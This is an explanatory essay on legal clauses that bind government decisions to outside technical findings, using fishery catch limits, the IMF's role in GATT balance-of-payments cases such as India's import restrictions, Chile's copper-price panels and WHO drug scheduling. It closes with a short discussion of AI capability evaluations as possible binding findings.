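# Binding government decisions to outside technical findings, from IMF determinations to AI capability evaluations

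## What it means to bind a decision to an outside finding

Some laws and treaties require decision-makers to accept the findings of a separate technical body. In the United States, for example, eight regional councils propose how much fish boats may take from federal waters each year. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fishing statute, their annual catch limits "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of their scientific committees or of a peer review process set up for the purpose (official text on govinfo). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) lists this requirement among the councils' current duties. A council member who thinks the scientists have undercounted the cod may say so at the meeting, but the council cannot lawfully set a limit above the recommended level, even if the member is right.

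Similar clauses exist in trade treaties, drug laws and health insurance rules. Legislators are now considering them for AI, where a test result might one day determine whether a company may release a model.

### The parts of the arrangement

The assessor is the body that makes the finding, here a council's scientific and statistical committee. Its members must be government employees, academics or independent experts with strong scientific or technical credentials. The deciding body is the one with the legal power to act, here the council, subject to the Commerce Secretary's approval. The two bodies are less independent of each other than the clause suggests, because each council appoints its own committee. Committee members must disclose their financial interests in fishing, but the rule that stops conflicted council members from voting does not cover committee members.

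Much then depends on the question the assessor is asked. In *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency in charge, describes how the limit is set. A council starts from the overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to the largest average yield the stock can sustain over the long run. The committee subtracts a margin for scientific uncertainty and recommends the result. The council sets its annual limit at or below that figure, and may aim for a lower catch in case the fleet exceeds the limit. Nobody asks the committee who should get the fish, or whether a port could survive a bad season.

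The recommended tonnage is the finding. A finding becomes a determination when a legal rule attaches a consequence to it, and the binding clause is the wording that sets how far the deciding body must accept the finding. Here the consequence is a ceiling, so a council may not exceed the recommended tonnage but may go below it for any lawful reason.

Someone may also have the power to reopen the finding, and the grounds for doing so matter as much as the binding clause. In the Australian state of Victoria, a panel of doctors answers medical questions in disputes over workplace injuries. WorkSafe Victoria's *7.6 Medical panel* says that any court, body or person must adopt the panel's opinion and treat it as final and conclusive. A worker who thinks the diagnosis is wrong cannot appeal it, but the Workplace Injury Commission's *Medical Panel in Conciliation* explains that a party who suspects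 a legal error can apply to the state's Supreme Court.

Some laws also include an override, a default rule, or both. An override is a power to set a finding aside or refuse to act on it, subject to any conditions in the law. A default rule settles what happens if the assessor or the deciding body fails to act. For instance, the United States and Canada share a stock of Pacific whiting and manage it through joint committees. When both governments approve the recommended catch level, the U.S. Commerce Secretary must implement it, under *16 U.S.C. § 7007*. According to the version of the statute on CustomsMobile, if they do not approve one, the Secretary sets the American catch alone after considering the committees' recommendations. Without that fallback, either government could leave the American fleet with no lawful limit by withholding its approval.

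### A scale of binding force

Legislators can give a finding anything from no legal weight to the last word. Six grades cover most of the range.

1. Advice. The deciding body hears the finding and does as it likes. In October 2025 staff of the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which manages menhaden outside the council system, said that the catch limit would have to fall by at least half for even odds of meeting targets meant to support striped bass. The commission cut it by 20 percent, as reported in WVTF's *Menhaden board cuts amount harvesters can catch along the Atlantic next year* (2025).
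2. Duty to consult. The deciding body must ask, and may then disagree. Before ruling on a council's fishing plan, the Commerce Secretary must consult the department that runs the Coast Guard about enforcement at sea, under a section of the Act reproduced by OpenJurist.
3. Duty to comply or explain. The deciding body may depart from the finding if it gives reasons. The same section comes close to this: a Secretary who rejects a council's plan must state in writing which law the plan conflicts with, and how. (The usual version is looser and accepts reasons of any kind.)
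4. Rebuttable presumption. The finding stands unless someone shows otherwise. Under the EU AI Act, a model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as having high-impact capabilities, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Its developer may argue that the model is an exception.
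5. Binding on facts but not on the decision. When the US Attorney General considers whether to control a drug, the health secretary's recommendations bind on scientific and medical matters, in the statutory text on Justia. The Attorney General still weighs the rest.
6. Automatic consequence. The finding decides the outcome. Under the same drug law, if the health secretary recommends against controlling a substance, the Attorney General may not control it.

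The drug law shows that one sentence of a statute can fall under two grades, depending on the finding. The fishing clause falls between the fifth and sixth grades, because the scientists set an upper limit and the council chooses beneath it. Statutory labels are a poor guide to how binding a finding is. In the same section of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, Congress described these committees' recommendations as "advisory in nature" but set the ceiling a few lines later.

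### Why governments tie their own hands

The obvious reason to bind a decision to an outside finding is expertise. When Congress was rewriting the drug laws in 1970, early drafts gave the Attorney General, whose office has no particular competence in pharmacology, sole power over which substances to control. The bill Congress enacted bound the Attorney General to the health secretary's judgment on science and medicine, as Marks recounts in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*.

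Some of the motives are practical. A 1948 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, said that a planned world trade organization would accept the International Monetary Fund's statistics as a matter of administrative convenience, to avoid doing the same statistical work twice. The clause survives in trade law. Under the text printed in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, governments "shall accept" the Fund's findings of fact. Binding findings also save time. After a Victorian medical panel gives its opinion, the commission handling the dispute usually allows the parties seven days to respond and then issues a certificate that ends the matter.

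A less comfortable reason is that deciding bodies do not always trust their future selves, as the menhaden votes illustrate. In November 2026 the commission's menhaden board voted 11 to 7 for further cuts of about 9 percent in 2027 and 17 percent in 2028, both measured against the 2026 quota, according to Shore Daily News' *ASMFC approves phased cuts to menhaden catch limits*. The commissioner who proposed the compromise pointed to New England lobster crews, who need menhaden for bait. His argument was reasonable, since the commission's own assessment found no overfishing and the target at stake was an extra margin for predators. But in most years someone will have a reasonable argument for a smaller cut, and a legislature that foresees this can remove the option in advance. Economists call that a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because the person who made it can no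 longer easily break it.

Rival countries have their own reason to rely on an outside finding, since neither has much cause to trust the other's scientists. If two countries fish the same stock, each gains when the other accepts a low estimate of its fair catch. A joint committee, or an outside body with no fleet, gives both a number they can accept without conceding that the other side was right.

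### The objection from accountability

Critics reply that a technical finding often contains a value judgement, and that voters cannot remove the people who made it. Pennington and Zorn (2023) make a constitutional version of this objection in *The Controlled Substances Act*. They argue that a provision tying American drug controls to an international body's decisions breaches the nondelegation principle, the rule that Congress may not give away its lawmaking power. This is an extreme case because the assessor is outside the country, but the worry also applies, less strongly, to domestic committees.

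The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council adopts a risk policy that states the probability of overfishing it will accept, and scientists apply that number when they recommend a catch. Its *Risk Policy Framework* allows a higher probability when a stock is plentiful and a lower one as the stock shrinks. Federal guidelines make a council's risk policy part of the definition of the scientific catch figure (Pacific Fishery Management Council, *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines*, 2019).

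The catch ceiling depends heavily on the risk of overfishing that the council accepts. Suppose the scientists set the overfishing limit at 10,000 tons, and the true limit is equally likely to be higher or lower. If the council accepts a 50 percent chance of overfishing, the ceiling is 10,000 tons. At 40 percent it drops to about 8,100 tons, and at 30 percent to about 6,500 (assuming a lognormal curve for the uncertainty, with a standard deviation equal to its mean). The biology is the same in all three cases, and only the accepted risk differs. The council, whose members are state officials, a federal official and people nominated by governors, chooses that risk in public.

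The answer is partial because scientists also make consequential choices earlier in the process. The latest menhaden assessment put the population 37 percent below the previous estimate, and most of the drop came from changes in method, including a new figure for how many of the fish die of natural causes. That figure changed the case for cutting a whole industry's catch, yet no council voted on it, and it is hard to see how one sensibly could.

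### Fact, prediction and acceptable risk

The objection has more force against some findings than others. Take an invented AI model whose developer wants to release it, and an outside team that tests whether the model can break into computer networks. The team's report might contain these sentences:

- In 50 attempts, with a stated set of tools and a stated budget, the model took control of a practice network 30 times.
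- If the developer releases the model with its planned safeguards, there is a 5 percent chance that within a year someone will use it to shut down a hospital.
- A 5 percent chance is too high.

The count of 30 successes in 50 attempts is a finding of fact. Another team repeating the test under the same conditions should get a similar result, though the sample is small and the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent. Failure is harder to interpret. If the model had failed all 50 times, its failure would be a fact, but the conclusion that it cannot do the task would be an inference. A true success rate of up to about 6 percent would still fit the data, and more skilled testers might have got better results.

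The 5 percent figure is a prediction that depends on things the team did not observe in the test, such as how many criminals will try, whether the safeguards hold and how quickly hospitals repair their systems. Nobody can check it soon, and a quiet year would prove little, since a 5 percent forecast already makes one likely. If a regulator blocks the release, nobody will ever learn whether the forecast was any good.

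Whether 5 percent is too high depends on who would be hurt, what the model is worth to everyone else, and how much danger the public has agreed to accept. No experiment bears on that judgment. Testers may have opinions about it, but their skill at testing doesn't give those opinions extra weight.

A law that required a regulator to accept the count of 30 would give up very little public control. Requiring it to accept the 5 percent estimate would give up a good deal more, though perhaps defensibly where others can check the forecasters' record. Requiring it to accept the judgment "too high" would give up the decision itself. In practice, a single finding tends to combine all three. A report that the model "exceeds the high-risk threshold" includes a forecast and a choice of tolerance, both made by whoever drew the threshold, even though it looks like a measurement. One way to separate them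 is the mid-Atlantic approach, in which a politically accountable body sets the tolerance before the experts apply it.

### Who tests AI models, and with what effect

The count of 30 comes from a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into the capability, the task, the exact system under test, the inputs, the standard for judging answers, the measurement and the analysis. The exact system includes the model's version, its settings, the tools it can use and its computation limit. Changing any of these makes it a different test, so a result reported without them means little. The paper distinguishes capability evaluations from studies of real-world impact, which measure what happens to people once a system is in use.

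The 5 percent estimate comes from a risk assessment, a judgement of how likely and how severe harm would be, given the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the people who will use it. A capability evaluation is one input to that assessment. A model that is very good at breaking into networks may pose little risk if only a few vetted defenders can use it, while a weaker one that anybody can download may pose more.

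In 2026 AI developers do much of the evaluation of their own models. Government institutes and independent groups, such as the non-profit METR, also test some models, generally by agreement with the developer. Schwab and colleagues made the fullest count of provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. They found 136 in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, where developers build most of the leading models. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some letting the developer or user choose between the two. Six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act.

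Even when a government does the testing, its findings are nearly always advisory. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, among the most active, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If the institute had run the 50 attempts on the invented model, it could have published the result and tried to persuade the developer to change the model or delay its release, but it could not have ordered either.

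Legal power is missing, and so are standards for judging the results. Most of the provisions that call for safety testing name the type of test but not the benchmark, the threshold or what would count as failure. Even if a legislature made the result binding, the regulator would not know whether 30 out of 50 was a pass.

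## Macroeconomic findings: the IMF in trade law and Chile's budget panels

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, generally forbids governments to limit the quantity of imports. It makes an exception for a country that is running short of monetary reserves, the foreign currency a central bank holds to pay for imports and debts. A government that wants to protect its manufacturers could falsely claim such a shortage. The drafters therefore assigned the assessment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which keeps statistics on nearly every country and lends to those in trouble.

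### Article XV:2, clause by clause

The binding clause is Article XV:2, which the WTO's *Article XV Exchange Arrangements* prints along with its history. It applies to the treaty's members acting jointly. They must "consult fully" with the Fund whenever they deal with problems of monetary reserves, foreign exchange arrangements or balances of payments (a country's payments to and from the rest of the world). In those consultations they must accept "all findings of statistical and other facts" that the Fund presents on the same subjects. If the Fund reports that a country holds $25 billion, its trading partners cannot argue for $40 billion, and the country itself cannot argue for $10 billion. (The Fund gets most of its data from governments, and a few have manipulated theirs.)

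Members must also accept the Fund's legal judgment on whether a country's action on currency exchange, such as rationing dollars, complies with the Fund's own treaty.

The last part of the clause gives the Fund the most authority. When members decide whether a country may use the emergency exception, they must accept the Fund's determination of what constitutes a serious decline in the country's reserves, a very low level of reserves, or a reasonable rate of increase. They must also accept its view of "the financial aspects of other matters" in such a case. A central bank can count its reserves, but how much it should hold depends on how bad a shock it should be able to survive, and economists disagree about that.

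The list in Article XV:2 includes "very low" reserves, the treaty's test for richer countries, but omits "inadequate" reserves, its test for developing countries. A lawyer who wants the Fund's opinion on adequacy to bind in a developing country's case therefore has to argue that it falls under "financial aspects".

The trade body makes the final decision, including on whether the import limits go further than the shortage requires. At the Havana conference of 1947–48, some delegates feared that the planned trade organization would be subservient to the Fund. They were told that the trade organization would have the final say on restrictions, whatever the Fund determined. In 1968, when Britain began requiring importers to lodge deposits, the Fund judged that the scheme went no further than Britain's reserves required. The trade body's working party still examined which products the scheme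 covered, how it affected trade and what Britain did with the deposits.

In practice, this freedom is limited. In 1973 a GATT committee concluded that Spain could no longer rely on the exception, and Spain complained that the committee had followed the Fund too strictly. Uruguay's delegate thought the Fund's findings on the state of Spain's payments were final, but that only the trade body could judge what they meant for Spain's import policy. Other governments answered that the Fund's determination and the wording of Article XV:2 left the committee no other possible conclusion. The members adopted the committee's report.

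### India's import limits

India had restricted imports on balance-of-payments grounds since 1950. After nearly running out of foreign currency in 1990–91, it reformed its economy and began to lift the restrictions, but they still covered 2,714 categories of goods in May 1997. In January 1997, the IMF had told the WTO's balance-of-payments committee that India's reserves were not inadequate and faced no serious decline. India offered to phase out the restrictions over nine years, then over seven, but some members wanted no more than five. The committee, which worked by consensus, could not reach one and closed its talks on 1 July 1997.

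Article XV:2 obliged the members to accept the Fund's finding when they made a decision, but it did not require them to decide and set no default outcome if they didn't. India had a say in whether they decided, and its limits stayed in place.

Two weeks later, the United States instead opened a formal dispute, and the WTO appointed a panel of three to hear it. The panel's report, *India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999), recounts that the panel wrote to the Fund in July 1998 with questions about India's reserves on 18 November 1997, the day the WTO had set up the panel. It asked whether India was then suffering a serious decline in its reserves or facing the threat of one, whether the reserves were inadequate or very low, and whether they were growing at a reasonable rate. It also asked what would have counted as serious, inadequate or reasonable in India's case.

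The Fund replied within two weeks. India held $25.1 billion in reserves, not counting gold, which was $5.6 billion more than a year earlier. That would pay for about six months of imports and was two and a half times the debt falling due over the next year. The Fund called the level adequate and saw no threat of a serious decline, provided that India managed its economy appropriately and contained the turbulence then spreading through currency markets. It used a threshold of $16 billion, the total of the money that could leave quickly: debts due within a year and foreigners' holdings of Indian shares and bonds. The Fund said a fall to "significantly below this level" would be serious, and reserves that low could count as inadequate. It warned that such assessments involve considerable subjective judgment.

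The panel then simplified the Fund's answer by treating $16 billion as the level the Fund considered adequate. The Fund had said only that reserves well below $16 billion would be a problem. The difference did not matter here because reserves stood at $25.1 billion, but it would have mattered a good deal if they had been $17 billion.

India objected that its central bank would not have changed course to defend the rupee in late 1997 unless it had seen a threat. India also offered four other ways to measure what it needed.

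| Yardstick | Reserves needed | India's $25.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of imports | $22 billion | Enough |
| Three months of imports, half of yearly debt service, and a month's trade to cover payment delays | Over $22 billion | Enough |
| Short-term debt and foreign portfolio holdings no more than 60 percent of reserves | Over $27 billion | About 7 percent short |
| Foreign assets equal to 40 percent of the currency, ideally 70 percent | $16 billion minimum, $28 billion desirable | Well above the minimum |

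The third yardstick, the only one India failed, seems to start from the same liabilities as the Fund's. Sixteen billion dollars is 60 percent of about $26.7 billion. If that is where India's figure came from, the two sides agreed on how much money might leave the country and disagreed on how large a cushion to hold beyond that. The size of the cushion is a choice about risk, which the data could not settle. Fishery councils make a similar choice when they set an acceptable chance of overfishing, but Article XV:2 gives the choice to the Fund, whose role corresponds to that of the fishery scientists.

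The panel did not have to confront the problem, because the Reserve Bank of India had contradicted its own government, writing in its annual report that the reserves looked comfortable "by any criteria" and could withstand unexpected shocks. The panel weighed the bank's statement, the Fund's letter and India's four yardsticks, and found that the reserves were not inadequate and faced no serious decline. It also checked the following months, when reserves dipped to $23.9 billion in December 1997, rose to $26.2 billion in April and stood at $24.1 billion at the end of June.

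India could fall back on a rule that a developing country need not lift its limits if doing so would promptly bring the shortage back. When asked about this, the Fund said India could manage its external accounts with macroeconomic tools alone, such as interest rates and public spending, and should remove the limits "over a relatively short period of time". It also recommended farm reform and opening up some of the product lines that India reserved for small firms.

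The Fund had put its forecast and those reform recommendations into the same answer, and the lawyers had to separate them afterward. Under GATT, no developing country has to drop its import limits on the ground that a different development policy would make them unnecessary. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, thought that requiring the reforms would probably have meant changing India's development policy. It upheld the panel's ruling because the panel had read the recommendations as extra advice, not as a condition for keeping the reserves safe.

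### The charge of delegation

On appeal, India also argued that the panel had delegated to the Fund its own duty to assess the case objectively. In *India* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the panel had given the Fund's views considerable weight. But it found no delegation, because the panel had "critically assessed these views" and considered other evidence, including the central bank's report, before reaching its own conclusions. India lost the appeal. It lifted the last of the disputed limits in April 2001, and its reserves kept growing.

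The answer defends the panel on the ground that it did not treat the Fund's determination as final, but Article XV:2 requires members to treat it as final. If the clause also binds panels, a panel that accepted the determination without question would have been following the treaty, and India's complaint should have failed for a different reason.

The United States had argued that the duty now falls on the WTO as a whole, including its panels, so the panel had to treat the Fund's determinations as conclusive. India replied that the clause refers to members "reaching their final decision", which happens in the balance-of-payments committee and the General Council (the body of all members). India also said that, on the American reading, the Fund's view of the financial aspects would determine whether the limits were legal.

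The panel did not decide whether it had to consult the IMF or accept the IMF's findings. It could avoid both questions because the WTO's dispute rules let a panel seek information from any source it chooses, and because it agreed with the IMF's reply. Neither side appealed on the point, and the Appellate Body declined to take a position.

Each reading has an awkward consequence. If the clause binds panels, India's four yardsticks were irrelevant, and a country in its position cannot answer the Fund with its own evidence. If the clause does not bind them, one part of the WTO may find a country's reserves inadequate while another has to accept that they are adequate. India's case was a poor test of which reading is right, because the central bank's report and India's own yardsticks would have supported the same conclusion without the Fund's letter. A useful test would need a country whose central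 bank disagrees with the Fund.

### When the Fund must be consulted

Two other disputes show the limits of the clause. In *Argentina – Footwear* (1998), the United States challenged, among other things, a 3 percent tax on imports that Argentina said paid for collecting trade statistics. Argentina argued that the tax was part of an economic program it had agreed with the Fund, and complained that the panel had not consulted the Fund about it. The Appellate Body held that Article XV:2 requires consultation only on problems of reserves, balances of payments or foreign exchange arrangements. A dispute over whether a customs fee exceeds the cost of the service is not such a problem, even when the Fund wanted the government to raise the money. The Appellate Body said that consulting the Fund might well have been useful, but that the panel was entitled not to.

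*Dominican Republic – Cigarettes* (2005) concerned, in part, a charge on imports that the Dominican government called a foreign exchange fee. Honduras argued that it was an unlawful import charge. The Dominican Republic defended the fee under a later paragraph of Article XV, which lets members use exchange controls and restrictions that comply with the Fund's treaty. The panel consulted the Fund, which answered that the fee was not an exchange restriction because importers paid it as a condition of bringing goods in, not of buying foreign currency. The panel reached the same conclusion and rejected the defense.

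In its letter, the Fund classified the fee under its own rules, and the panel then decided for itself that the fee broke trade law. The two roles were harder to separate in India's case, because the Fund had said both what a serious decline would be and that India did not face one, which left the panel little to decide.

### The developing-country critique

India's broader complaint was that panels would decide questions the treaty had given to a committee of governments, which could weigh a country's circumstances and let it phase out its limits slowly. India argued that once a complainant could go to a panel instead, it would have no reason to agree to a slow timetable in the committee. The panel would also apply a narrower legal test and give the Fund's opinion more weight. India added that the United States had twice tried to amend the balance-of-payments rules, in 1954 and in the trade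 round that created the WTO, and that developing countries had resisted both times.

The Fund is also an odd choice of referee. It lends on conditions that often include freer trade, and it had been telling the WTO since 1995 that India could drop its import limits within about two years. An assessor that has recommended a policy for years will find it hard to report that the policy is premature. Votes in the Fund also rise with members' financial contributions, so the country bringing the complaint had far more say in the Fund than India did. Admirers of the Fund can point to Britain's import deposits in 1968 as a case in which its finding favored the country restricting trade, but critics may reply that Britain also had a large share of the votes.

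The panel replied that leaving the matter to the committee alone would be worse, because a member can in practice block the committee from recommending anything against it. A government could then keep its limits for as long as it liked after the shortage had passed, and other countries' exporters would have no remedy.

The reply is convincing on the figures, since somebody has to determine how many dollars India holds and the Fund's number was not in dispute. It is less convincing on how large a reserve India should have kept. A finding on that question commits a country to a level of risk that its citizens bear, and under the treaty they can contest it only through their government, which the clause requires to accept the finding. The members could have set the acceptable level of risk themselves, for example by agreeing how many months of imports a country's reserves may cover, and left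 the Fund to do the measuring, but they never did.

### Chile's panels

Chile uses outside findings in its own budgeting. The treasury depends on copper revenue from the state mining company Codelco and from taxes on private mines, and copper prices swing widely. Since 2001 Chile has therefore planned its budget around the structural balance, an estimate of what the government's surplus or deficit would be if copper sold at its long-run price and the rest of the economy were producing at its trend level. This requires an estimate of the long-run price, and a finance minister who has promised spending will tend to estimate it high.

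Two panels of independent experts supply forecasts for calculating Chile's structural balance. The current rules are in a decree of July 2026, the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026). Experts join an open register, work unpaid and may serve up to six consecutive years. The finance minister fills each panel to at least twenty members from names proposed by the Autonomous Fiscal Council, an official watchdog. Legislators, ministers and most public employees are ineligible. If fewer than fifteen members of a panel submit forecasts, the government must repeat the consultation.

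Each copper expert forecasts the average inflation-adjusted price for each of the next ten years. The budget office, known as Dipres, averages each expert's ten figures into one. It drops the highest and lowest of these averages, averages the rest and rounds to the nearest cent. It then publishes every forecast with the expert's reasoning but not the expert's name.

Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026) gives the answers of that year's 24 panel members. The lowest ten-year average was 414.7 US cents a pound and the highest 631.0. The other 22 averaged 537.3 cents, so the reference price for the 2027 budget is 537.

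Trimming made almost no difference that year, since the average of all 24 is about 536, but it limits the effect of a false estimate. If the most pessimistic expert had sent in 1,000 cents instead, out of mischief or because someone had asked, a plain average would have risen by 24 cents. The trimmed average would have risen by only 8, because the rule discards the 1,000. The rule protects much less well against two such experts. If the two most pessimistic had both sent in 1,000, one of those figures would have been kept and the price would have risen by about 31 cents.

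The trend-output panel works differently, and the ministry does more of the work. As Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del PIB No Minero Tendencial 2026* (2026) records, 25 experts forecast output outside mining, unemployment and inflation, quarter by quarter. Officials drop the highest and lowest forecast for each quarter, average the others and feed the results into a statistical model that separates the trend from booms and slumps. For 2027 the model gave trend growth of 2.6 percent. The experts never say what the trend is for that year. They predict what will happen, and a model that the ministry chose and published turns their predictions into a trend. (They do estimate trend growth directly for the four years after that, using assumptions that the ministry provides.)

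### From forecasts to a budget

The basic formula is short:

structural balance = actual balance − cyclical adjustment

The cyclical adjustment is the revenue that the government owes to good times, and it is negative in bad times. Officials work it out separately for each kind of revenue:

adjustment = revenue − revenue × (trend ÷ actual)^elasticity

For copper revenue, "trend" is the panel's reference price and "actual" is the market price. For other taxes and health contributions, they are trend and actual output outside mining. The elasticity, which measures how strongly the revenue responds, is 1.46 for Codelco's copper payments, so a 1 percent rise in the copper price raises those payments by nearly 1.5 percent. It is 1.17 for taxes on the big private mines and 1.04 for value-added tax and similar taxes. The decree excludes temporary tax measures that soon reverse. Under a separate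 rule for lithium, it counts income above its seven-year average share of the economy as a windfall.

Suppose copper averages 600 cents in 2027 and trend output is 1 percent above actual output. The revenues below are invented figures in millions of dollars and leave out the smaller items.

| Revenue | Actual | Trend ÷ actual | Elasticity | At trend | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelco copper payments | 2,000 | 0.895 | 1.46 | 1,701 | 299 |
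| Private copper taxes | 4,000 | 0.895 | 1.17 | 3,513 | 487 |
| Value-added and similar taxes | 30,000 | 1.010 | 1.04 | 30,312 | −312 |
| Total | 36,000 | | | 35,526 | 474 |

If the government runs an actual deficit of $5,000 million, its structural deficit is $5,474 million, because $474 million of its income was a windfall. To meet a structural deficit target of $4,500 million, it has to find $974 million in savings or new taxes. The panel exists to stop the minister from using the market price of 600 cents as the reference price, which would eliminate the copper adjustments and reduce the shortfall to $188 million.

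Using data from 2001 to 2025, Dipres estimates that each cent off the reference copper price lowered both structural revenue and allowable spending by an average of $34 million. The previous panel had put the price at 438 cents. At the historical rate, the move to 537 cents would allow more than $3 billion of extra spending a year, though the true effect depends on copper revenue and the market price.

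A rise of that size is a little suspicious. La Segunda's *Copper at US$6.4* (2026) reports that copper had reached about $6.40 a pound in May 2026, far above the $4.38 that the 2025 panel had expected over ten years. One expensive year does not prove a ten-year forecast wrong, but the next panel raised its long-run figure by 23 percent, before allowing for inflation, and the experts were probably partly following the market. New information about mines and demand may justify some of the increase. Any part it does not justify lets the government spend more during booms, which Chile adopted the rule to prevent.

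The experts also make choices that belong to the government. One of them wrote that the copper price could stay well above its historical average, but forecast a return to near that average out of caution. How cautious the budget should be is a political question, and the government already answers it when it sets the target. An expert who lowers a price forecast to be cautious answers it a second time, anonymously. The lithium rule handles caution better. It never adjusts revenue upward after a lean year, and the ministry put that choice in the decree, where anyone can criticize it.

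### What the minister keeps

The government has little room to depart from the panels' figures in its calculation. When the central bank revises past output data, officials must rerun the model, but the decree says that this does not allow them to change the experts' forecasts. The Fiscal Council sends observers to the panels' opening sessions and receives the spreadsheets before publication, so it would probably catch a minister who quietly changed the copper price.

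The ministry has other ways to influence the result. It may hold an extra consultation during the year if events give good reason to expect a significant change in the copper price or trend output, and the Council's opinion on whether to do so is not binding. It may replace an expert if it gives reasons and asks the Council first. Large and systematic forecasting errors are one acceptable reason. This test is sensible for yearly figures but hard to apply to a ten-year average, because members serve six years. The minister also sets the elasticities and writes the method. The 2026 decree replaced one from 2023, which had replaced one from 2022. The ministry must present any change to the Council but does not need its consent, and public consultation is optional.

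The experts decide how much copper revenue counts as a windfall, but the government sets the target for the structural deficit. (In 1985 the US Congress tried a stricter design, in which an outside official's figures triggered automatic spending cuts, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Bowsher v. Synar*.) The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral del CFA* (June 2026) reported a persistent worsening of the structural balance. The budget office projected a structural deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for the year, even after corrective measures, and the Council wanted further measures so that the government could meet its own target. The government could run that deficit without tampering with the copper price. The panels had made the deficit easier to see, which was all the decree required of them.

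## Drug control: where health experts decide the science

In international drug control, the World Health Organization (WHO) judges what a drug does to the people who take it, whereas Chile's experts supply numbers for a formula. The Single Convention of 1961 covers opium, coca, cannabis and related drugs. A 1971 treaty covers many other mind-altering drugs, including LSD, amphetamines and tranquilizers. Under both, governments sort drugs into schedules, which are lists that carry different degrees of control. The 53 member governments of the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on changes to the schedules.

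### From notification to vote

Under the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, a government or WHO starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General that a drug may need to be added to a schedule, moved to another or removed. The Secretary-General passes the notice to the treaty's parties, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs and, if a government sent it, WHO.

WHO gives the question to its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, which, as Global Initiative explains, reviews how psychoactive substances affect public health. Before WHO proposes control of a new drug, it must find that the drug can cause dependence and that it stimulates or depresses the nervous system enough to disturb movement, thought, perception or mood. Alternatively, it can find that the drug can lead to abuse and ill effects like those of a drug already on the schedules. In either case, WHO also needs enough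 evidence that people abuse the drug, or probably will, and that the resulting public health and social problem warrants international control. It then sends the Commission its assessment, which covers the drug's medical usefulness, and recommends control measures.

Whether a problem warrants control is partly a policy question. Pharmacologists can measure dependence, but they have no special skill in judging how much dependence justifies the burden of policing a medicine. The drafters of the 1971 treaty still let WHO make some of that judgement, much as the drafters of GATT let the IMF decide what counts as a very low level of reserves.

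The binding clause applies when the Commission takes up the report. WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission also bears in mind economic, social, legal, administrative and any other factors it considers relevant. Suppose WHO finds that a sedative causes dependence and that rural hospitals need it. A delegate who accepts the clause cannot dispute that need, but she can argue that traffickers are flooding her region with the drug, or that her customs service cannot police another one, and vote on that basis. Because the treaty sets no limit on these other factors, a government that dislikes a finding can usually cite a lawful reason to vote as if WHO had reached a different one.

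A change needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 of the 53, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The decision takes effect 180 days after the UN communicates it. Within that time, a government may give notice, with reasons, that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly added drug. This opt-out is narrow, because the government must still apply a minimum set of controls. For a drug in Schedule I, the strictest list, these include licences, prescriptions and penalties for breaking the rules.

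Any party can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council may confirm, alter or reverse it. The Council's members are also governments, and the treaty does not repeat the rule that WHO's assessment settles the science when it describes the Council's review. A government that lost in the Commission could arguably raise its scientific objections again there.

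### The older treaty

The Single Convention (United Nations, 1964) has no such clause about science, but it allows the Commission to change a schedule only in accordance with WHO's recommendation. If WHO recommends Schedule II for a new drug, the Commission can put it in Schedule II or do nothing, but it cannot choose Schedule I. The Commission decides by a simple majority of those voting and can reject a recommendation for any reason or none.

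The two treaties therefore give WHO different kinds of influence. Under the 1961 rules, WHO controls what the Commission can vote for, but no one is required to accept its scientific findings. The 1971 rules require the Commission to accept those findings but give it more freedom in deciding how to act on them. The extent of that added freedom became a practical question in 2014.

### Ketamine

In March of that year, China notified the UN that ketamine belonged in Schedule I of the 1971 treaty (O'Neill Institute, *Scheduling Ketamine Under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971*). Ketamine is used recreationally, but it is also an essential anaesthetic for people and animals. The Global Drug Policy Observatory at Swansea University warned in *The ketamine controversy, continued* (2015) that Schedule I would sharply reduce its availability for surgery in poor rural areas and in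 emergencies. WHO's committee reviewed the evidence and advised against any international control.

At a meeting in January 2015, delegates had the secretariat ask the UN's lawyers whether the Commission could schedule the drug anyway, according to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015).

On one reading of the treaty, WHO has a veto. The treaty requires WHO to send an assessment and propose controls if it finds that a drug meets the tests, and the Commission's power to add the drug comes in the next paragraph. On this reading, if WHO finds that the abuse of ketamine does not warrant control, the Commission cannot add it. The Transnational Institute's *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate* made a similar argument, that WHO's conclusion limited what the Commission could decide. The institute complained that the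 secretariat had put WHO's recommendation in an annex and told delegates simply to decide whether they wanted ketamine in Schedule I.

The rival reading relies on the wording of the binding clause, under which only medical and scientific matters are determinative. On this reading, a recommendation about control is neither medical nor scientific, so the Commission could accept everything WHO had found about ketamine and still schedule it because of trafficking. This fits the list of other factors better, since those factors would matter much less if they could only count against control, but it fits the order of the paragraphs less well.

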